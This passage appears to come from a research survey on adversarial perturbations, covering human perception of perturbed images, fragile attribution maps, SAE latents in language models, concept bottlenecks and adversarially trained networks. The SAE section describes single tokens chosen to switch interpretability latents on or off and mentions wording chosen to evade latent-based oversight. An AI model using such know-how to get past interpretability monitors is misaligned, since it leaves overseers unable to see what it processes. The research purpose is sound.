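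The bias was reliable even at 2 brightness steps and grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was small. In the third experiment, people made the predicted choice 52% of the time at 2 steps, compared with 85.3% for a network not used to compute the perturbations.

People can show this kind of bias without seeing a different object. Someone shown two pictures of an omelette, neither of which looks at all like a cat, still has to choose one. If the perturbation decided the choice on 4% of trials and people guessed on the other 96%, they would make the predicted choice 52% of the time. A very slight resemblance that tipped every choice a little would produce the same result. When participants classified single altered pictures, they made relatively few errors even at 16 steps. In Zhou and Firestone's terms, the perturbation made the omelette look very slightly more like a cat without making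 it appear to be one.

The result indicates that at least part of the pattern that sways networks in these perturbations also sways people in the same direction. That part may consist of ordinary visual cues too faint to notice. Given a choice between perturbations from two kinds of network, people preferred those from vision transformers, whose perturbations followed the edges in the picture more closely. Goh likewise found weak traces of robust features in perturbations. But people's choices on individual pictures correlated only weakly with a network's, at 0.13 to 0.29, so much of what sways a network evidently has little effect on people.

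### Changes that alter what people report

Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks affect what people see much more strongly. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed 119 people pictures one at a time, for a fifth of a second each, and asked which of nine kinds of animal they saw. The researchers had altered the pictures using either a standard ResNet50 or versions of it trained to withstand perturbations.

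Perturbations of size 30 from a network trained at an L2 budget of 3 stopped people from reporting the original animal about 90% of the time. When the perturbations targeted a particular animal, people reported that animal 60% of the time, compared with about 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from the standard network had almost no effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target animal. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on a very brief glimpse.

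These changes are small only compared with the distance between unrelated photographs, which is typically about 130. Gaziv and colleagues chose 30 as their limit because people can still recognise objects under random noise of that size, not because they can't see the noise. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L2 size of 30 changes every value by about 20 brightness steps. People can see a change that large, and it is ten times the smallest change in the untimed experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues.

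An adversarially trained network can succeed at steering people without being a good model of their judgement in general. Reznik and colleagues tested four such networks on pictures designed to make the networks disagree, and each one matched people's choices only about half the time, as guessing would.

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*, also changed people's answers by altering images, though their largest alterations were plainly visible. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces, monkey faces to look human, and patches of noise to look like human faces. People saw each picture for at least a second. At the largest size, which changed pixel values by about 28 brightness steps on average, the best method made people call a human face a monkey 64% of the time. That method used a model fitted to face neurons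 in a monkey. The most effective untargeted distortion, which scrambled the picture, did so 14% of the time.

The group also tried perturbations computed on an ensemble of standard networks, much as Elsayed and colleagues had, but did not limit people to a very brief look. These perturbations were generally ineffective even at the largest size. A perturbation can thus bias a forced choice between two nearly identical pictures but hardly ever change what someone calls a single picture.

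### When the picture no longer shows its original class

If nearly everyone who looks at an altered picture of a dog calls it a cat, it is no longer clear that they are wrong. Elsayed and colleagues relied on people with unlimited time to confirm that their altered pictures still showed the original class. They pointed out that anyone trying to fool such people would need another way to establish what a picture shows.

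Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, found that this problem affects a standard robustness test, which uses the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and allows changes of up to 8 brightness steps per value. Their best network classified 73.71% of the attacked pictures correctly. They predicted from many training runs that larger networks and more data would raise accuracy only to about 90%.

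To find out why, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the network had got wrong. On average, they got only about 64% of them right. If people would get all the other 7,371 right, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The three did much better on the unaltered versions, so the attack caused most of their errors, rather than blurry originals.

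The group counted a picture as valid if at least two of four raters (the three people and the language model GPT-4) gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures were invalid, meaning they no longer visibly showed their original class. In 39% of these, most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network, often because the attack had drawn a recognisable object of that class. In the rest, no class was clear. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy rose to 79.49% and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.46%.

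Three raters from the team that built the network are a weak basis for an exact figure, and nobody labelled the other 7,371 pictures. The attack also targeted the network, so one aimed at people might produce more invalid pictures within the same budget. But some clear examples are enough to show that a fixed budget does not guarantee that a picture keeps its meaning, and the group found many.

Such pictures distort measurements of fragility. If an attack within the budget changes a picture of a dog so that people call it a cat, a dog-head unit should stop responding, but this correct change raises its measured sensitivity.

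The error is likely to be largest for robust networks. A standard network often fails after a change of one or two brightness steps, while the picture still plainly shows the original object. An attack on an adversarially trained network needs a larger change, which people tend to recognise. Researchers who compare the two at a large perturbation budget may therefore exaggerate how fragile the robust network's features are, unless they ask people what the altered pictures show.

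People may disagree about what a picture shows. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes pictures made to lie on a network's boundary between two categories, such as frog and turtle. The variation in people's answers to a picture correlated with how long they took to respond. For pictures like these, the share of people who still see the original class is more informative than a label of valid or invalid.

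### People and networks at the same size of change

Yuan and colleagues estimated how large a change moves half the pictures into the target category, for people and for an ensemble of standard networks. They reported the changes as mean squared errors, which the table converts into the root-mean-square change per pixel value, in brightness steps.

| Intended change | People | Standard networks |
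|---|---|---|
| Human face to monkey face | 27 | 1.4 |
| Monkey face to human face | 23 | 2.1 |
| Noise to human face | 8 | 73 |

For the two changes between faces, people needed perturbations 11 to 19 times as large as the networks did. As with the monkeys' neurons, this overstates the difference, because the researchers could search directly only on the networks. The last row seems to show the opposite, partly because the search failed to find the best perturbation for the networks. Replacing the noise with the nearest photograph of a face would have taken a change of only about 43 steps. The networks also had to prefer "human face" to 1,000 other classes, while people only had to say whether they saw a face. Still, a face is evidently easy to suggest to people when the picture contains nothing else.

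Gaziv and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing their perturbations on a second network of the same kind, trained from different random weights, so that neither it nor the people had been the direct target of the search. People needed about twice the perturbation budget to be disrupted as often as the adversarially trained network. The standard network was far more sensitive than people to perturbations computed on another standard network. Adversarial training therefore removes most of the large gap in sensitivity between people and standard networks on this task. The remaining factor of two may partly arise because any network is an imperfect substitute for a human brain when researchers search for perturbations.

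The L2 changes of 2.5 to 4 that reversed the preferences of IT sites were far smaller than the 30 that Gaziv and colleagues used to steer people's reports. This difference would be expected if the brain combines many neurons into a judgement steadier than any single neuron's response. But the two sizes do not measure the same kind of sensitivity, because each neural perturbation targeted one recording site, while those shown to people targeted a network's choice of category.

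## Explanations that change while the model's answer stays the same

A small perturbation to an input can change the explanation of a network's answer without changing the answer. For example, an attribution map might highlight one part of a chest scan as the evidence for a diagnosis, then highlight a different part of a near-identical scan with the same diagnosis. The network may depend on different evidence in the two scans, the method that produces the maps may be unstable, or the way researchers compare the maps may exaggerate the difference.

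### Why a gradient can turn while the output stands still

The simplest attribution map rates each pixel by the size of its entry in the gradient of S, the network's score for the predicted class. The gradient can change quickly even where S hardly changes, and the map changes with it.

The function S(x, y) = x + 100xy has gradient (1 + 100y, 100x). At the point (0, 0), S is 0 and the gradient is (1, 0), so a gradient saliency map gives all the importance to x. At (0.01, −0.01), S is again 0, but the gradient is (0, 1), so the map gives all the importance to y. On the straight line between the two points, S never rises above 0.0025.

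The rate at which the gradient changes is the curvature of S, which the Hessian matrix H records as a table of second derivatives. A small perturbation δ changes the gradient by about Hδ and changes the output by about

g·δ + ½·δᵀHδ,

where g is the gradient at the starting point. With a curvature of 100, a perturbation of size 0.01 can change the gradient by 1, while the curvature term changes the output by only 0.005. The other term, g·δ, vanishes if the perturbation is at right angles to the gradient, and an image with 150,528 values has a great many such directions.

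A feature and its attribution map can therefore be fragile for different reasons. The checkerboard detector's response is fragile, but its gradient is the same set of weights for every image, so its map never changes. Applying one nonlinear function to the weighted sum doesn't make the map unstable, because the gradient still points along the weights and every pixel keeps its share of the importance. The gradient can change direction only when the network combines several such units.

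### Maps that move from a truck to a cloud

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for perturbations that turn the gradient in this way. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that a small classifier, SqueezeNet, labelled correctly, and allowed each value to change by up to 8 brightness steps. They required the altered photographs to keep their labels, and the network's confidence hardly changed.

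The group tested three kinds of map. The first used the plain gradient. The second, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over a series of images between a neutral reference image and the photograph, then multiplies that average by the difference between the photograph and the reference. The third, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activity on the photograph with its activity on the reference image and traces the difference back to the pixels.

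The group compared maps by the rank correlation of all pixel scores and by the share of the 1,000 most important pixels that stayed in the top 1,000. Two random sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image would overlap by about 2%. The perturbations lowered both measures much more than random noise did, though they affected integrated gradients least. One perturbation moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it in all three kinds of map, while the network still classified the picture as a trailer truck.

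Even when the group only added random noise, raising or lowering each pixel by 8 steps, the maps' top 1,000 pixels before and after the change overlapped by less than 30% on average for every kind of map. But the maps' overall shape did not change substantially, which suggests that the overlap can fall a lot without much visible change.

They found similar fragility in influence functions, which explain an answer by listing the training images that most affected it. For a network that distinguishes roses from sunflowers, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five after a perturbation of 8 steps. In one case the network became more confident that a picture showed a sunflower, while the most influential training images changed from sunflowers to pink and red roses.

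Ghorbani and colleagues did not conclude that the methods were broken. A gradient map is meant to give the network's sensitivity at one image, and it does so correctly before and after the perturbation. In the two-variable example, for tiny changes, S depends only on x around the first point and only on y around the second. It is a mistake to read such a map as showing which part of a picture the network generally relies on.

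### How much of the change comes from the measure

Suppose the most important pixels form thin vertical lines, and a perturbation shifts them all one pixel to the right. The overlap falls from 100% to zero, although the explanation is the same for any practical purpose. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues, in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, argue that small shifts like this account for much of the reported fragility. They count a pixel as matched if it lies close enough to an important pixel in the other map. Their score is

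|N_w(A) ∩ B| / k,

where A and B are the sets of the k most important pixels before and after the perturbation, and N_w(A) contains every pixel in a square window reaching w pixels in each direction from a member of A. With w = 0, this is the ordinary overlap.

For integrated gradients on two collections of small images, handwritten digits and clothing, the attack of Ghorbani and colleagues left an overlap of around 40%. With windows of 3 by 3 pixels, the score was above 90%. But windows also raise the score for unrelated maps. The comparison used the top 100 of each image's 784 pixels. If both sets of 100 were scattered at random, the ordinary overlap would be about 13% and the windowed score about 70%. Part of the rise from 40% to 90% therefore comes from the windows making the test easier.

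The same problem affects their results for ImageNet, where they added random noise and compared the top 1,000 pixels.

| Training of the ResNet50 | Kind of map | Exact overlap | Score with 7×7 windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Gradient | 38% | 79% |
| Ordinary | DeepLIFT | 29% | 76% |
| Ordinary | Integrated gradients | 26% | 71% |
| Adversarial | Gradient | 17% | 72% |
| Adversarial | DeepLIFT | 56% | 97% |
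| Adversarial | Integrated gradients | 19% | 73% |

Randomly scattered pixels would score about 63% with windows of this size. Important pixels usually form clusters, so the true chance level is uncertain, but most of these windowed scores are less reassuring than they look. Adversarial training made maps more stable on the smaller datasets, but on ImageNet it lowered the exact overlap for two of the three kinds of map.

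Kamath and colleagues also showed people pairs of maps and reported that 70% of the responses agreed with the windowed score and 30% with the exact overlap. But they counted people as agreeing with the windowed score if they saw the maps as different but could relate both to the picture, or if they preferred the perturbed map. The survey is weak evidence that people see the maps as the same, because someone who picked one of the two maps at random would count as agreeing half the time. Windows a few pixels wide also cannot account for a map that moves from a truck to a cloud.

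Numerical distance between saliency maps can miss a change that matters, because it weights all pixels equally, including the many that people would ignore. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two altered versions of a map. The version numerically closer to the original map kept only 36% of that map's 50 most important pixels, while the more distant one kept 92%.

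The group also showed why reducing curvature does not always stabilise a map. Let I_i and I_j be the importance scores of two pixels, and let H_i and H_j be the rates at which these scores change with the input. The average gap between the scores, along paths to inputs within a distance ε, is at least

(I_i − I_j) − (ε/2)·‖H_i − H_j‖.

Two pixels with scores of 0.50 and 0.49 swap order if one score shifts relative to the other by just over 0.01, while scores of 0.50 and 0.10 require a shift forty times as large. A map with many nearly equal scores can therefore have an unstable ranking even when the curvature is modest.

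Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, object to an earlier step in these tests, the choice of which images to compare. A network may give two images the same label, one with near certainty and the other by a narrow margin, and then the explanation perhaps ought to change. They therefore compared only images with similar scores for the predicted class, using a small image generator trained separately for each original picture.

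They applied their measure to well-trained networks and to others trained for only one or two passes through the data. On CIFAR-10, the well-trained network was 83.9% accurate and the other was 56.9% accurate. An older measure of stability ranked integrated gradients last among the methods on the better CIFAR-10 network but fourth on the worse one. The new measure ranked the methods in the same order on both. They took this as a sign that it captures weaknesses of the method rather than the network.

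That is a useful property, but similar outputs do not guarantee similar computations. In the example S = x + 100xy, the two points have the same output, but their gradients are different, and correctly so. A measure that only holds the output fixed would count this real difference against the gradient method.

More stable explanation methods can also be less accurate. A method that gave every image the same map would be perfectly stable but explain nothing. Kiourti and colleagues measured fidelity, which is how well a map's scores predict the drop in output when researchers blank out sets of pixels. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was the second most stable method but had the lowest fidelity. Integrated gradients had higher fidelity but was among the less stable methods.

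### SAE latents after a change of one token

Researchers can explain what a language model is processing by listing the SAE latents that are active. Li and colleagues measured how much this list changes when one token changes. They tested Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B, with SAEs of about 16,000 to 131,000 latents. Their four datasets contained harmful requests, business headlines, positive lines from film reviews, and sentences about art. They paired each text with an unrelated one, such as a sports headline, and used 200 pairs for each combination of dataset, model and SAE.

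The group replaced or added a single token and compared the lists of most active latents before and after. When they chose the token to disrupt the original list, only about 20% to 30% of it remained. When they chose it to make the list resemble that of an unrelated text, the overlap between the two lists nearly doubled, and in one example it rose from 27% to 61%.

They also tried to switch selected latents on or off, and succeeded with over 60% of them, and with about 90% when switching them off. These are not rates for all latents, because many of the tests used latents that were active on one text of a pair and inactive on the other, which guaranteed that they could change. The attempts consistently failed on the least active latents, many of which may never activate on any input.

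To check whether the perturbations had also changed the language model's own activity, the group trained simple classifiers, called probes, on that activity. Each probe detected the broad topic or tone of one dataset with at least 90% accuracy on the original texts. The table shows how much the probes' miss rate rose after the perturbations, in percentage points.

| What the probe detects | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B |
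|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 2.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| Business news | 1.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Art or humanities | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The group concluded that the perturbations did not substantially alter the model's internal representations. But their measurements show only that one broad concept per dataset survived. The latents carry much finer distinctions, and some of those may have changed in the model too. The comparison also favours the probes, because the group chose the tokens to change the latents. Tokens chosen to cause probe errors might do so more often.

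### What ordinary synonyms do

Li and colleagues also ran a control that better reflects ordinary use. They asked another language model to produce 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. On average, 66% to 73% of the most active latents stayed the same, depending on the model and SAE, so even a harmless change of wording replaced about 30% of them.

Yet the synonyms never switched the selected individual latents on or off (0.0% for all five combinations of model and SAE). The result for switching latents on means little, because that test used the least active latents, which even the worst-case tokens could not activate. The result for switching them off is more informative, because that test used the most active latents, which worst-case tokens could usually suppress.

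The worst-case success rates therefore do not measure how often these explanations fail by accident. Readers have some reason to trust the few strongest latents on ordinary text, at least when the wording varies by one synonym, but they should expect the full list of active latents to change considerably. Anyone who uses latents for oversight also has to consider people who choose their words to evade it.

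### Does a small edit mean a small change in meaning?

Even a worst-case change in a latent shows fragility only if what the latent describes is still in the text. Li and colleagues rely on an assumption to connect the two. They suppose that for any two texts,

L₁·d_text ≤ d_meaning ≤ L₂·d_text,

where d_text is the number of tokens that someone must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other, d_meaning is the distance between their meanings, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants.

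A single token can negate a sentence, so L₂ has to be large, which means the assumption allows any one edit to change the meaning a lot. The lower limit is also unconvincing, because it requires ten successive synonym swaps to together change the meaning substantially.

Some of the group's own examples show the problem. In one, "Federated sales decline in August" became "Federated defenses decline in August". A latent for retail news ought to respond less to the second headline. In another, the name of a software component replaced "Depot" in a headline about Office Depot. If latents for shops turned off and latents for programming turned on, they would be responding correctly to the changed text.

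Other examples are better evidence of fragility. The group tested one latent, which public labels associate with verbs such as "hurled" and "fled", on a sentence in which a man hurls a radio against a post. Replacing "several" with "Mesozoic" earlier in the sentence switched the latent off at "hurled", although the verb was still there. This example holds the described property fixed, as a test of fragility should. Without a check that every perturbation does the same, the 60% and 90% figures count some correct responses along with the fragile ones.

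### The model, the SAE or the threshold

The encoder gives each latent a score, w·h + b, where h is the model's activity. A final rule sets low scores to zero, and a latent is active only if the rule keeps its score. The SAEs for Gemma 2 use a separate threshold for each latent, while those for Llama 3 keep only the k highest scores. The score changes in proportion to the change in h, but the final rule can turn a tiny change in score into a jump in the latent's value.

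Suppose the activity has length 100, the weights w have length 1, and a latent's threshold is 10. If the score is 10.5, changing the activity by length 1, or 1%, can lower the score to 9.5, and the latent drops from 10.5 to zero. If the score is 40, the activity must change by at least 30 along w before the latent switches off. So the threshold can't be the main reason when a strongly active latent disappears.

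Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, measured the threshold's role in SAEs that keep only the k highest scores. They paraphrased texts and counted how often active latents stayed active. In a set of GPT-2 SAEs, each with 12,288 latents and k = 128, rare latents (those active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs) stayed active only 46.7% of the time.

Whether a latent stayed active after paraphrasing depended largely on how close it was to the cutoff. Among the latents nearest the cutoff, 94.1% became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. One rare latent had just made the cutoff, ranking 128th with a score 0.022 above that of the highest rejected latent. After a paraphrase that kept the content of the sentence, it ranked 155th and was inactive. It had dropped only 27 places out of 12,288, but anyone looking at the active latents would have seen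 it disappear.

This crowding at the cutoff depends on k. When the group raised k from 32 to 128, the share of rare latents that stayed active fell from 64.5% to 49.7% on average. Making the SAE four times as wide changed that share by less than 2 percentage points. The larger k also improved the SAE's reconstruction of the model's activity, so a researcher who chose k by reconstruction error alone would have picked the value that gave less stable explanations.

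Huang and colleagues then trained new SAEs to keep a text's active latents ranked above their closest competitors on a paraphrase. This raised the share of rare latents that stayed active from 46.7% to 55.5% on texts the researchers had not used for tuning. They had not changed GPT-2, so at least that part of the fragility came from the SAE. The rest could come from the SAE, the model or the paraphrases, since some rare latents may respond to exactly the wording that a paraphrase removes. On Gemma 2 9B, the new training made almost no difference.

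The cutoff may also explain Li and colleagues' results with synonyms. The latents they selected were the most active, so these were probably far from any threshold. The 30% of the list that changed may have been mostly weaker latents. But the cutoff cannot explain the effect of the worst-case tokens, which moved latents far up or down the ranking by score.

| Original headline | Replacement | Latent's rank before | Rank after |
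|---|---|---|---|
| Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut | "estate" for "bounce" | 9,715 | 9 |
| Colgate to cut workforce | "mycelium" for "to" | 4 | 1,247 |
| Update 1: Philippine Shares End Up 0.7 Percent | "Explanation" for "Percent" | 8 | 3,006 |

A latent near the top of the list scores well above the cutoff, so its score usually has to change substantially for it to leave or reach that position. Because the score is a weighted sum of the model's activity, the activity must have changed along the latent's direction. This is compatible with the probe results, since activity can move far along one direction without moving along another at right angles to it.

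The activity may have moved along that direction for several reasons. The model may have represented a new concept, as it should when someone adds "mycelium" to a headline. Changes in other features may have added up along the same direction through interference. Or the SAE may have learned an encoder direction with a fragile component, like the faint checkerboard in the brightness detector. Training several SAEs on the same activity could help separate these cases. If latents with the same description respond to the perturbation in all of the SAEs, the cause is more likely to be in the model. If a latent responds in only one, the cause is more likely to be in that SAE.

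### Models that have to answer through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models remove some of this uncertainty by making the explanation part of the computation. The model first scores an image for named concepts, such as striped wings or a yellow belly, and then computes its answer from those scores. If the scores change, the change can't come from a separate explanation tool, because there isn't one.

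Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, compared models of this kind with standard classifiers built on the same ResNet-50. They altered pictures with an image generator, either by adding noise to the numbers from which it produces a picture or by reversing some of its named concepts, such as a wing colour, before it produced the picture. The table shows how often each model changed its answer on pictures of 200 bird species, with 15 concepts.

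| Change | Standard classifier | Concept bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Noise of size 0.8 | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 concept reversed | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts reversed | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts reversed | 90.0% | 90.4% |

The concept bottleneck was slightly less stable in every row. After the group corrected for testing nine sizes of change, only the difference at five reversed concepts remained statistically significant. So the named concepts did not make the model more robust here, but there is little evidence that they made it much less robust.

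The high rates by themselves are not evidence of fragility, because reversing a concept changes what the picture shows, and a bird with different markings may belong to another species. Noise may have the same effect, since even the smallest amount changed an average of 0.4 of the generator's 15 concepts. Nobody checked which species the altered pictures showed.

On an easier task with ten classes and 18 concepts, the largest amount of noise changed an average of 8.4 of the generator's concepts but only 0.02% of either model's answers. When the group added ten classes that resembled the original ones, the concept bottleneck's answers were somewhat more stable than the standard classifier's. At one noise level, 7.4% of the bottleneck's answers changed, compared with 9.9% of the classifier's.

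Zhang and colleagues also got mixed results with worst-case perturbations. The concept bottleneck held up better than the standard classifier against the most damaging noise they could find, but worse when they reversed the most damaging concepts they could find. They think this helps explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether such models are robust. The tests used generated pictures, and the researchers had added the concept layers to already trained networks, so models that learn their concepts from the start may behave differently.

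Concept bottlenecks also show that an explanation can change for good reason while the answer stays the same. Suppose a model identifies a species by adding its scores for striped wings and a yellow belly. A picture with scores of 1 and 0 has the same total as one with scores of 0 and 1, so the model gives both the same answer. A faithful explanation has to differ between the two pictures because the evidence does.

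## Whether training for robustness produces features people recognise

A dog-head unit may be fragile because its weights include a faint component unrelated to dogs. If so, training that removes this component should leave a unit that responds to dog heads and little else. Adversarial training is the standard way to make networks robust, and early results suggested that it also makes their features easier to recognise. Later experiments support this only for some kinds of picture.

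### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training searches for weights θ that keep the average loss low, where the loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the network does on an image x with label y. Adversarial training uses the worst-case version of each image instead. Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, write the problem as

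min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

The inner maximisation finds an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so researchers approximate the solution with a few gradient steps per image. Chen and colleagues used seven steps and an L2 budget of 3.

For a linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. Suppose the classifier chooses between the labels y = +1 and y = −1 by the sign of w·x. The worst perturbation of size ε lowers y·w·x by ε‖w‖, whichever patterns the weight is on. Weight on a pattern therefore helps only if the two classes lie far apart along that pattern compared with ε. In the earlier example, the class averages were 20 apart for brightness but only 0.1 apart for the checkerboard. A perturbation of size 1 can reverse the evidence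 from the checkerboard but hardly weakens the evidence from brightness, so training pushes the weight on the checkerboard towards zero.

Giving up predictive patterns makes a model less accurate on ordinary photographs. Adversarial training raised the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' ResNet-50 on attacked ImageNet photographs from 0.35% to 36.11%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary ones from 76.13% to 57.90%.

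The formula doesn't reward features that people can name, and it doesn't constrain the network's answers on pictures further than ε from every training image.

### From striking pictures to tests with people

The first evidence that training for robustness produces recognisable features came from pictures, which researchers mostly judged by eye. By 2019, they had found that adversarially trained classifiers had much smoother gradients than ordinary ones. They had also found that changing an image to raise an adversarially trained network's score for a class could produce recognisable objects, whereas doing this with an ordinary network tends to produce noise-like patterns.

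Tausani, Muratore and colleagues later tested this impression with 25 people in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025). For output units of a ResNet-50, such as the one for "cup", they searched for the picture that activated the unit most strongly. Choosing among 12 categories, people recognised the adversarially trained network's pictures about as accurately as real photographs, but did much worse with the standard network's. However, the picture that activates a unit most strongly is only one of many that activate it.

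Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, studied model metamers, which are images that produce nearly the same activity at some stage of a network as a natural image does. They started from noise and adjusted it until the activity matched, without requiring the result to look like anything. The network then gives both images the same label. If people ignore the same differences as the network, they should recognise the metamer too.

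A fragile feature changes even when the picture looks the same to people. Metamers test for the opposite failure, in which pictures that look different to people produce the same features. A network can have this problem even if its features are robust. The brightness detector, for example, is very robust, but a plain grey square is a metamer of any photograph with the same average brightness.

When people chose among 16 categories, they recognised metamers from the early stages of ten standard networks but were close to chance on those from the last stages. Adversarial training made the late-stage metamers more recognisable in every version tested, while training on random perturbations of the same size did not. Smoothing the metamers of a standard network helped somewhat, but less than adversarial training. Even so, people recognised late-stage metamers from adversarially trained networks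 less well than natural images.

More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Among 26 networks, some adversarially trained and some not, robustness and recognisability correlated at 0.73, but mostly because the adversarially trained networks scored higher on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of AlexNet, an older image classifier. One filters out fine detail before it shrinks its internal maps, and the other begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex. The two were equally robust, but people recognised the first one's metamers much better. Something about adversarial training other than the robustness it produces therefore seems to make metamers more recognisable.

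Other networks also recognised the metamers of adversarially trained networks better than those of standard networks. Feather and colleagues inferred that adversarial training removes some of the invariances that arise by chance and are peculiar to a single network.

Tausani and colleagues searched for pictures that kept an output unit active while differing as much as possible from a reference picture, either in their pixels or in the activity of a chosen layer. At every depth, people recognised the pictures from a network trained with an L2 budget better than those from a standard network. But the advantage shrank when the search maximised differences in deeper layers. Those searches tended to change the viewpoint or the number of objects rather than brightness and contrast. For a network trained with an L-infinity budget, recognition stayed high or rose with depth, but the observers in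 that test were other networks, not people.

### How many images count as a dog

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, connect robustness to the whole set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and raising the probability of the class until it passed 90%. They then estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy with the participation ratio,

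(Σλ_i)² / Σλ_i²,

where λ_i is the variance of the samples along their ith principal direction. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. For a standard network, the set for each class had about 3,060 dimensions, while the set of real photographs of the class had about 10. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost any image, so a small perturbation may be enough to reach it.

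Salvatore and colleagues calculated the average squared distance from a random image to a randomly placed ellipsoid. It falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid's dimension rises from a few to 3,072. A squared distance of 50 is still an L2 distance of about 7, while an L2 change of 0.5 reduces an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to zero accuracy. The calculation therefore explains why higher dimension should make a network more fragile, but not why real networks are as fragile as they are.

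Across 18 networks, dimension fell as accuracy under attack rose. The group showed samples from four of them.

| Accuracy under attack | Classes with recognisable samples | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on class |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 |

Recognisable samples appeared only in the most robust networks, and only for the classes with the lowest dimension. A network can therefore become much more robust before its samples are recognisable.

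The 90% cutoff may account for some of the fall in dimension, because it picks out unusually extreme images from the robust networks. These networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they classify correctly, while standard networks are often at least 95% confident about photographs. The researchers also judged the samples themselves instead of running an experiment like Feather and colleagues'.

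### Training on brain recordings

Networks can also become more robust when trained to match brain activity. In *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied networks trained both to classify photographs and to make a late layer's activity resemble human brain scans from one visual area. Networks guided by later visual areas were more robust than those guided by earlier ones. Guidance from random noise, or from brain responses to the wrong pictures, did not produce the same gains.

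One explanation is that brain guidance teaches networks to use coarser patterns, which have lower spatial frequencies. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. People rely mostly on a band of 28 to 56 cycles to recognise objects. Shao and colleagues measured how much of each network's adversarial perturbations fell into each band, on the assumption that attacks concentrate on the frequencies the network is most sensitive to. The share in the human band had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in robustness, and the share below 3.5 cycles had a correlation of 0.87.

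The group then tested whether these bands cause the robustness. They scrambled everything outside a chosen band in 30% or 50% of the training images, which made networks rely more on that band.

| Band left intact | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Human band | Lower |
| Low frequencies | Similar or slightly higher |
| Human band in some images, lowest frequencies in others | Lower |

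The low-frequency networks shifted towards coarser patterns far more than the brain-guided networks had, but gained much less robustness. Spatial frequency therefore cannot explain most of the benefit of brain guidance, despite the near-perfect correlation. Shao and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how brain guidance arranges categories in the network's activity. Their experiments measured robustness and similarity to brain scans, but did not test whether people could recognise the features.

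Adversarial training does not necessarily make networks more like brains. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026) took pairs of categories, such as cars and boats, and found the direction in neural activity that best separated them, both in recordings from two monkeys and in the late activity of many networks. They then checked whether images that lay far along this direction for one monkey or network also did so for another.

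| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey and the other | 0.57 |
| Standard networks and monkeys | 0.29 |
| Adversarially trained networks and monkeys | 0.27 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

The adversarially trained networks had become more like one another without becoming more like the monkeys. This is compatible with the finding that such networks are better at controlling monkey neurons, because control depends on how responses change when someone alters an image, whereas this correlation depends on how observers rank a fixed set of images.

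### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

Reznik and colleagues looked for disagreements between robust classifiers on images far from ordinary photographs. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures that two classifiers assigned to different classes with high confidence. Sixty people then chose between the same two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

The four classifiers used to make the pictures matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The two classifiers paired for each picture always disagreed, so anyone who sided against one sided with the other, and the four scores had to average about 50%. But a single classifier that judged as people do could still have scored about 86%. Ambiguous pictures don't explain the result either, because even when all ten people agreed, each classifier matched them only about half the time.

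The group also tested 17 robust classifiers that it had not used to make the pictures. On average, the classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with participants noticeably more often than the less robust ones.

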